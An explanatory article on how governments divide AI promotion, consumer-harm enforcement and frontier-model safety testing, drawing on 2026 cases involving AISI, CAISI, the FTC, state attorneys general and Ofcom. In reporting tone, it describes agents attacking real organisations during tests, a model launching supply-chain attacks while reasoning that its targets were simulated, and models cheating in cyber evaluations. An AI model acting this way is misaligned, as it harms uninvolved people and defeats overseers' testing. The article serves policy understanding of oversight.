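# How governments divide AI promotion, present-harm regulation and catastrophic-risk evaluation among institutions

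## The three jobs and the kinds of body that do them

Governments encourage people and firms to use artificial intelligence (AI), police the harms it already causes, and test the most capable models for dangers that could kill many people or put AI beyond human control. Countries with an active AI policy have mostly spread these three jobs over ministries, regulators and technical institutes, and the oldest of the institutes dates only from November 2023. The division determines who can examine a model before its public release, who can order a company to change it, and whether those officials are also responsible for the industry's growth.

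One recent release shows how much the three jobs differ. On 17 November 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6.2 Astra, a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time).

An official in charge of promotion would begin with access and price. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reported that Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers could use the model from the first day. Developers who build it into their own software pay $8 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI also reported that it scored better than its previous model on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The official would then consider the buyers, asking whether a small manufacturer can find staff who know how to use such a tool, or whether a hospital's purchasing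 rules allow it. The official would consider danger mainly as a reason buyers might hold back.

A consumer-protection authority would want to know whether the product is now giving customers unsafe advice, helping swindlers, leaking private data or falling short of the company's promises. Such evidence builds up slowly, because somebody has to suffer a harm and report it. A lawsuit over an earlier episode illustrates the legal tools available. On 16 November, the day before the launch, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack by about 700 of its AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint is based on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance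 law. Bonta wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) had meanwhile been testing for the most extreme risks. Between 10 and 13 November it tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had taken five months to build and had no deliberately planted weakness. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model broke in on all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber safeguards were off during the test, so AISI warns in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results do not show what an ordinary customer could get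 the model to do.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in its own assessment. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, according to the system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model) quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

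None of these inquiries can replace another. Even if GPT-6.2 Astra harmed no customers for a year, the Zero Energy result would still be valid. A much weaker model, of no interest to AISI, could reject loan applicants because of their ethnicity. The hacking skill that AISI measured is also worth money to a firm that wants to test its own defences.

### What each job involves

Promotion is government work to increase the development and use of AI. It includes adoption programmes, grants, computing capacity, procurement and export support. In August 2026, for example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) announced that it was joining the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up AI innovation. It said it would contribute through centres for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure. NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department, also houses the federal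 body that tests frontier models.

Present-harm regulation applies the law to harm that AI already causes to identifiable people, such as discrimination, fraud, privacy breaches, unsafe advice or abusive images. Because the victims are identifiable, there is usually a complaint to investigate, a loss to measure and someone to compensate. Much of the law predates AI. California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices of any sort, so Bonta could use it without an AI statute.

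Catastrophic-risk evaluation tests frontier models for possible harm on the scale of mass casualties, crippled infrastructure or loss of human control over AI. Official texts also use the terms severe, serious or extreme risk. Because no such harm has happened, the evidence has to come from experiments. Testers measure what a model can do and then reason, with much less certainty, about what a criminal, a hostile state or the model itself might do with that ability. Zero Energy established that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into one well-defended simulated network, but how likely anyone is to use it that way with the safeguards on is a separate judgement.

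| | Promotion | Present-harm regulation | Catastrophic-risk evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at | The market: who uses AI, who builds it, what stands in the way | The deployed product and the company's conduct | The model, often before release |
| Evidence | Adoption surveys, investment, productivity figures | Complaints, incident reports, company records | Experiments on what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold |
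| Legal power | Money and contracts; little power to compel | Investigations, fines, orders, lawsuits | Usually none |
| Time horizon | Several years of growth | Harm that has happened or is happening | Events that may never happen, and models one or two generations ahead |
| Usual home | Economy, trade or technology ministry | Consumer, data-protection and sector regulators; attorneys general | Technical institute, often inside a technology or commerce ministry |

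In practice, agencies do not keep strictly to one job. In the California suit, the state is using a consumer-protection statute against a company that the state says lost control of its own agents, the sort of event that safety institutes exist to anticipate. AISI, conversely, publishes mostly on hacking, biology and loss of control, but its publications also include work on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, a framework for measuring how models assist fraud, and a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity.

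### Evaluators, regulators and ministries

An evaluator is a public body that tests models and reports its findings but cannot give orders, so its influence depends on who listens. In a factsheet on AISI's work, the UK government names AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts as the audience, and says the findings help companies decide what to release.

Companies sometimes fix problems that outside evaluators report. SecureBio, a private organisation that tests models for biological risks, received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with one layer of protection switched off rarely refused a type of dangerous request that earlier models had refused. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new variant that refused every time. Neither SecureBio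 nor a government evaluator could have required the change.

Evaluators' weak point is access to models. They mostly rely on developers to let a government body test a model voluntarily, often before release, and developers can decline because no law requires them to agree. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI for pre-release testing, though it had granted access to similar American organisations.

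A regulator has legal power to demand information, impose duties, fine or prohibit. An attorney general has similar powers, but Bonta, who can subpoena a company as he did OpenAI on 30 September, has to ask a court for penalties. Such powers may bring out information that companies don't publish. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, while disclosing only 27 to the public. But a regulator can act only within its statute, must be able to prove its case, and faces companies that can afford to fight it in court for years.

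A policy ministry is a government department headed by a minister, or by a secretary in the United States. It writes strategy, drafts laws and spends money, and it routinely weighs growth against safety. Governments nearly always give the job of promoting AI to a policy ministry. They often place evaluators there too, which raises the question of how independent a body is from the politicians above it.

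A unit inside a ministry has the least independence. AISI is one such unit. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a research organisation within the UK's technology department. Ministers can change such a unit's priorities, budget, staff or name largely by their own decision. In October 2026, for example, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) passed on a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the US evaluator to the White House. There they would answer to the president's science-policy director and to the national cyber director, whom the Commerce Secretary had invited to co-manage the unit six months earlier.

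An agency at arm's length has its own management and usually its own board. Ministers set its broad aims and appoint its head, but leave daily decisions to the agency. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, is one example. An independent regulator has more independence. The law forbids ministers to direct its decisions in particular cases and makes it hard to dismiss its leaders over unwelcome decisions. European Union law requires national data-protection authorities to act with complete independence. A government can still restrict an independent regulator's budget, or a parliament can change the law that governs it.

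Distance from government can hinder work on catastrophic risks, because much of what is known about attackers and weapons is secret and a unit close to government can get it more easily. AISI consulted the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security, when building its recent cyber tests. In the United States, NIST runs a taskforce on AI and national security through its evaluator, and more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026.

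A body with more power is not necessarily more independent. Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) point out in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* that the EU's AI Office has legal powers under the EU's AI Act, while Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) has no regulatory powers. Yet the AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, so it is formally no more independent than AISI. Singapore gave the role of safety institute to a university centre.

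### The first institutes and their changes of name

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body, of a kind first set up in 2023, that mainly evaluates advanced AI. The idea came out of Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Mohanty and Bharadwaj recount that companies had until then briefed officials about the risks of their models, and that at Bletchley they committed to independent testing. Britain and the United States announced institutes that month, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and the EU soon set up their own or gave the role to an existing body. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, found that the British, American and Japanese institutes were technical bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI, but with no general responsibility for AI and no regulatory powers. At a second summit,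 in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to form an international network. Some of these bodies have since dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's institute (AISI) replaced it with "Security" on 14 February 2025. In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that it would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still testing for safety and vulnerabilities. In 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence", a change that Dinner (2026) traced through NASA in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. By October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The international network is now called "Advanced AI Measurement,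 Evaluation and Science". Australia's institute still had "Safety" in its name in May 2026.

### Three design choices

The names matter less than three decisions about who works with whom, and governments have made these decisions differently.

One question is whether the same body handles both promotion and safety. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a mission that includes both. The centre is industry's main point of contact in the US government and leads tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. Students of regulation call this combination a dual mandate, meaning that one agency has a legal or practical duty both to promote an industry and to protect the public from it. Companies may share more with an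 agency that supports them, and too few people understand frontier models to staff two agencies. The worry is that a test result that is bad for the industry also undermines the agency's own mission to promote it.

Governments must also decide whether the same institution should handle catastrophic risks and present harms. Both involve the same companies and often the same models, and IAPS records the complaint that the early institutes specialised too much and might neglect fairness and bias. But an agency responsible for both may spend most of its time on present harms, because people who have lost money or been refused a job write letters and call their representatives, while nobody complains about a pandemic that has not happened.

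The remaining choice is whether the body that tests a model should also be able to block it. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra four days before the launch and published its results two weeks after it, but had no power to delay the release. A tester that could block models would not have to wait for an invitation, which Anthropic reportedly withheld. But developers might then treat every test as a licensing exam and show the testers no more than the law required. A different body can also hold the power to restrict a model. ITPro notes that in June 2026 the United States used temporary export restrictions to cut off foreign users from two of Anthropic's models.

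## How governments test frontier models for catastrophic risks

Neither AISI nor its American counterpart can require developers to provide a model, so they need a developer's consent to begin an evaluation. Dealing with companies is therefore a large part of an evaluator's work. IAPS found that the first British, American and Japanese institutes focused on safety evaluations and supported them with research, standards work, and cooperation between government, industry and the public. IAPS also recorded complaints that the institutes might duplicate the work of existing standards bodies, and that their close relationships with companies, though productive, might affect their impartiality.

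### The access agreement

Developers usually consent through a memorandum of understanding, which sets out what both sides intend but is not normally enforceable in court. According to AISI's list of its own work, it agreed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. In May 2026 it began a collaboration with Microsoft that covers testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards.

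The US evaluator, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. They provide for tests before a model's public release, further assessment afterwards and joint research, and they allow testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in 2024, which the government renegotiated to match the Commerce Secretary's directions to CAISI and President Trump's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed that both were still in effect under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

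NIST's announcement contains no minimum testing period, no deadline for companies to hand over models and no duty to respond to findings. Later that month the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, an executive of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called CAISI the right home for this work and approved of how it brings companies together "on a voluntary basis".

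Evaluators can test an open-weight model without an agreement with its developer, because anyone can download and run it. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months in its earlier tests. If that gap holds, a dangerous skill that testers find in a closed model will be freely available within about half a year, whatever the closed model's developer decides.

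### What the developer hands over

The developer gives testers access to a checkpoint, a saved version of the model that may differ from the one customers eventually get. For tests of the most dangerous skills, the developer also reduces or removes the model's safeguards. When a model refuses a harmful request, testers learn how well its safeguards work but little about what it could do without them, which matters because a thief or a determined user may find a way past them. NIST says that developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

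The choice of checkpoint can change the result. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release in April 2026 and published its findings. It then received a newer checkpoint of the same model, which did better and completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before.

### A worked example: measuring hacking skill

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports the results for that checkpoint and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The core tests were self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI defines each task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

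AISI uses a model's successes and failures across all the tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

AISI then fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the most capable models at each date. If the horizon starts at L₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

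L(t) = L₀ × 2^(t/d).

In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time *d* at 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. A doubling time of 8 months multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 in a year, and one of 4.7 months multiplies it by about 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then had horizons well above even the faster curve. AISI said it could not yet tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a new trend.

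The direction of the trend is much better established than its rate. The February estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering, imply a doubling every 4.2 months. But AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest taking 12 hours, and few human timings for them. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the test can show only that its limit is higher.

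AISI also caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones, and it acknowledges that the cap understates what the newest models can do. In separate work with the security company Irregular, AISI found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the field's usual token budgets. A test with a small token budget may therefore miss a skill that an attacker could draw out with a larger one.

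Short tasks don't show whether a model can carry out a whole attack, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed the harder "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. Both networks were small and undefended, and the models started with a foothold inside.

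AISI built Zero Energy, the range that GPT-6.2 Astra later solved, to answer that objection. The security firm SpecterOps worked with AISI on the range, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Constantin reported that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI could then compare the best models on its hardest range only by how quickly and cheaply they solved it.

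### Biology, chemistry and loss of control

In biology and chemistry, testers cannot carry out a full attack, even in a simulation, so they rely on indirect evidence. They ask how much further a person could get towards a weapon with the model's help than without it. The think tank IFP expects CAISI to develop these tests with departments that already have the expertise, such as Energy and Homeland Security. Testers also study safeguards. In October 2026, AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked and largely preserved the models' other abilities, but its effects did not necessarily last when someone else trained the models further.

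Tests for loss of control examine what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. AISI has published tests of whether models can copy themselves, break out of the closed environments they run in, or sabotage safety research. In September 2026 it found that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks reach victims through software or suppliers they trust.

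On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine hacking test. The agents had open internet access, and some of their safety filters were off. AISI had run the challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

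*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation to find out why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack on people who had nothing to do with the task. In its written reasoning, the model frequently concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The investigators advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Otherwise a developer could dismiss almost any bad result from a simulated test.

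Cheating by models also makes testing harder. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Its staff therefore have to read what the models did as well as count their successes.

### Who gets the report and what they can do with it

Developers are best placed to act on test results, since they can repair a safeguard, delay a release or restrict who may use the model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. Transformer found several of AISI's discoveries in the safety reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, but none from CAISI. The difference may partly reflect what companies choose to publish, so it is only a rough measure of CAISI's testing.

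Developers can restrict access to some of a model's features. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity features of GPT-6 Astra (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Astra was the first model that OpenAI had rated "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI made both the rating and the decision to restrict access itself. AISI said in December that its tests supported the rating, but Astra's successor was already on sale by then.

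Other government bodies also receive findings. AISI works with the NCSC, which turns what it learns into advice for businesses. In the United States, experts from several agencies may join CAISI's evaluations and give feedback through its taskforce on AI and national security. Access to the models has been uneven elsewhere in government. IFP notes that the agency that defends America's critical infrastructure still could not use Mythos Preview weeks after its release.

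### What the work requires

Catastrophic-risk testing needs computers that can contain a model built to break into other systems, whereas a consumer or data-protection authority can do most of its work with lawyers, investigators and ordinary office computers. After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. It tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed their design, with help from the NCSC (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). AISI had given the agents internet access because real attackers have it, so the tighter controls may make some tests safer but less realistic.

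Staff cost far more than running a finished test. IFP budgets about $350,000 for a typical CAISI specialist, including a salary of $195,200. At the median cost per run, the 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy come to about $2,000. IFP thinks senior researchers would need more than the ordinary federal pay scale allows. AISI also pays less than private companies do, but according to its website it has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

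Testers also need classified information about attackers and weapons, which an ordinary regulator has little reason to hold. For this reason, CAISI can test in classified environments. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director in September 2025.

### Budgets and staff

Published budget figures for CAISI, the US evaluator, differ because they cover different things. The $55 million figure, from a letter to congressional budget-writers, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), covers all of NIST's AI research and measurement work. Only $10 million of that was for CAISI. CAISI's 2026 budget is about $15 million, which consists of that $10 million plus roughly half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years.

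| Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|
| $55 million | All NIST research and measurement on AI, including CAISI |
| $10 million | CAISI's share of that sum |
| About $15 million | CAISI's budget for fiscal 2026, with the year's part of the loan |
| $27 million | The president's request for CAISI for fiscal 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate of what CAISI needs each year for all its assigned tasks |

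According to Transformer, AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. If the comparison uses the $15 million figure for CAISI's budget, AISI has somewhat less than $90 million a year, close to what IFP thinks CAISI needs. At IFP's cost per specialist, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of its budget that Britain devotes to this work.

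### Where the process breaks

In September 2026, AISI lost early access to American models, a problem that more money could not have solved. ITPro reported on 9 September that Anthropic had left AISI out of the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so for one of its models. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described the request as AISI's second blow that month. The two companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before Politico's report.

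The administration dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption lasted at least a month if counted from the first news about Mythos 5.1. AISI had needed agreement from both the developer and the developer's government.

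Access can also come too late to be of much use. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy for four days, finishing only four days before the launch. Most runs fitted easily into that schedule, but GPT-6 Astra, a slower model, had needed a median of 42.6 hours per run, nearly half of a four-day window. In four days, testers can run attempts in parallel, but they cannot easily investigate a strange result, fix a faulty test and start again. The developer then has only days to correct a serious fault unless it postpones the launch.

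No one has to act on what the testers find. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it is not trying to impose requirements on developers. In the United States, the rest of the government can also disregard CAISI's findings. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models a few days before the Commerce Department's export restrictions took it offline in June 2026, but Transformer concluded that the results had little influence on the decision. Proposals to make access compulsory would settle who gets to see a model but not who must respond to the results.

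Some findings are published late or not at all. AISI made its 4.7-month estimate in February but published it in May, after two models had already outperformed it. There are good reasons to withhold some results, since a detailed account of a model's dangerous skills could help someone misuse it. The American restrictions went much further. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. In August Fortune (2026) reported that the White House would also share its framework for vetting models before release only with the companies that might take part. One assessment bearing CAISI's name still appeared after the June order. It was a joint study with AISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and AISI listed it among its own publications in July.

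## How regulators handle harms that AI already causes

Unlike an evaluator, a regulator can penalise a company. But it must first identify a legal duty, gather evidence of a breach and hear the company's defence, a process that usually takes months.

Ofcom, the UK's communications and online safety regulator, took a small AI case through every stage of enforcement. It concerned Undress.cc, a "nudification" site that used AI to turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires services that publish pornography to run highly effective age checks, whether the images are photographs or AI-generated. Ofcom began checking the industry's compliance in January 2025 and opened an investigation into the site's owner, Itai Tech Ltd, that May. Under the procedure set out in Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply*, Ofcom would issue a provisional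 notice if the evidence pointed to a breach, and the company could respond before the final decision.

On 20 November Ofcom (2025) fined Itai Tech £50,000 for the missing age checks and £5,000 for not complying with a legally binding request for information. The company had blocked British visitors soon after the investigation opened, which Ofcom took into account in setting the fine. The company had also recently applied to strike itself off the UK company register, according to BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks*. The fines go to the Treasury. Ofcom was enforcing a duty to keep children from seeing pornography, and it made no finding about the people whose photographs users had uploaded.

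A pre-release model test differs from such a case at nearly every step.

| Step | Present-harm case | Pre-release model test |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A complaint, a news report or the regulator's own inquiry | A developer's agreement to share a model |
| Standard | A duty in law | Tasks and thresholds that the testers choose |
| Information | Binding demands, with penalties for ignoring them | Whatever the developer agrees to provide |
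| Proof | Evidence that the company broke the duty, strong enough to survive a legal challenge | Repeated experiments on what the model can do |
| Company's reply | A right to answer before the final decision | Informal discussion with the testers |
| Result | A fine, an order or a lawsuit | A report, on which the developer may or may not act |
| Time | Months or years | Days or weeks |

AISI can publish a result that embarrasses a developer without having to prove wrongdoing, but a regulator that denied a company its right to reply would probably lose in court.

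### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer regulator in the United States, has no general AI statute to enforce. It relies mostly on the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

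Deception is usually easier to prove than unfairness, since investigators can compare what a company promised with what it sold. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which it had accused of deceiving customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". The firms agreed to pay $930,000 in total. But when a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, the company may not have made any false promise. The FTC would then have to argue unfairness, which means proving the injury and weighing it against the product's benefits. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of this part of the Act. It usually negotiates an order instead, and the company risks heavy penalties if it later breaks it.

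The FTC can also demand information without accusing anyone. In September 2025 it sent orders to seven companies offering consumer chatbots. Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots* (2025) lists questions about how the companies make money from users' attention, develop and approve chatbot characters, and test for harm to children before and after deployment. An evaluator would ask some of the same questions, but the FTC was asking the companies to describe their own testing.

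In 2026 the FTC's work moved closer to that of the evaluators. It opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies that summer and confirmed it on 30 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises reports by two American broadcasters, the legal question is whether the companies' conduct breaks the FTC Act. The FTC had not yet said which conduct it meant. By mid-October it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas about their recent safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

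*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the inquiry also extends to METR, the non-profit that tests models. This could give the FTC technical evidence that it would struggle to produce itself. It could also make developers more guarded with METR, which depends on their cooperation, if they expect what they share to reach a law enforcement agency.

### The state attorneys general

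State attorneys general enforce their own consumer laws and need no federal permission to sue. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their state courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer. They allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others. They also allege that OpenAI misled consumers about safety and did not adequately disclose known risks.

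The states suing OpenAI want court orders to change how ChatGPT works, along with civil penalties and damages. Some of their demands go well beyond ordinary consumer protection. Xinhua reports that they want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. The headline of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) refers to another accusation that has little to do with chatbots and children. Florida, which in June became the first state to sue OpenAI, has asked a court to stop the company from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. If a court granted such a request, a judge would have to decide what counts as an aligned model or an adequate guardrail, and specialists disagree about both. Some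 states are also writing separate laws for frontier models.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack, including parental controls and break reminders. It conceded that no system is perfect and said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) adds that the company introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with tighter guardrails, in August. The states still have to prove their allegations. Only eight attorneys general are suing, seven of them Republicans, compared with the 42 who took part in litigation against Meta in 2023. Even so, OpenAI has reason to take the suits seriously. As Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, they came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

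The case of Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters ranging from cartoon figures to therapists, shows the risk of regulators acting slowly. A wrongful-death lawsuit in 2024 alleged that its chatbots had drawn a child into an exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Several states then began investigating and identified potential violations of consumer and privacy law. By October 2026 the company was in bankruptcy, and 40 attorneys general were asking the court to protect users in any sale of the business. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that the company had restricted some features for minors voluntarily, so a buyer could lift the restrictions. The company also held many private conversations about users' mental health and relationships. An earlier court order might have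 settled what would happen to the restrictions and the conversations before the company ran out of money.

### Britain's division by subject

Britain has no single regulator for AI. Each existing regulator applies its own law when AI turns up in its field, so one product can answer to several of them. (In the European Union, national market surveillance authorities have a comparable job under the AI Act.)

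The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, which covers personal data both when a model is trained and when it is used. It can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) deals with market power. Since April 2025, it has also been able to fine firms up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without first going to court.

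The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces the Equality Act 2010, which covers discrimination by software as well as by managers. The commission can support individual claims. It helped fund a courier's case against Uber Eats over facial-recognition checks, which settled in 2024.

Regulators usually act after a harm has occurred, but medical devices are an exception. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, and the maker must show that it meets safety requirements before selling it. Because this classification depends on the maker's stated purpose, a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot and disclaims any medical use can usually avoid these requirements, even if millions of people ask the chatbot about their symptoms.

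Four regulators coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which Ofcom, the ICO and the CMA founded in 2020 and the Financial Conduct Authority joined in 2021. They compare plans, do joint research and have piloted a shared advice service for firms with AI products that more than one of them regulates. The forum cannot extend its members' powers or order them to take up a case. The equality and medical-device regulators are not members.

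### Ofcom, X and Grok

The investigation of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, tested this division on a much larger company. Around the end of 2025, people began asking Grok's account on the social network X to undress people in photographs. In a study cited by Computer Weekly, the research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Some of the images users reported showed children.

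Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and a week later opened a formal investigation into whether X had assessed the risk of illegal content, taken proportionate steps to prevent it and removed it quickly. X soon introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of real people. Ofcom continued its investigation and sent X legally binding information requests the following week. In February and March, its researchers also used accounts and devices under Ofcom's control to see how X and Grok behaved, which Digital Policy Alert describes as a behavioural audit.

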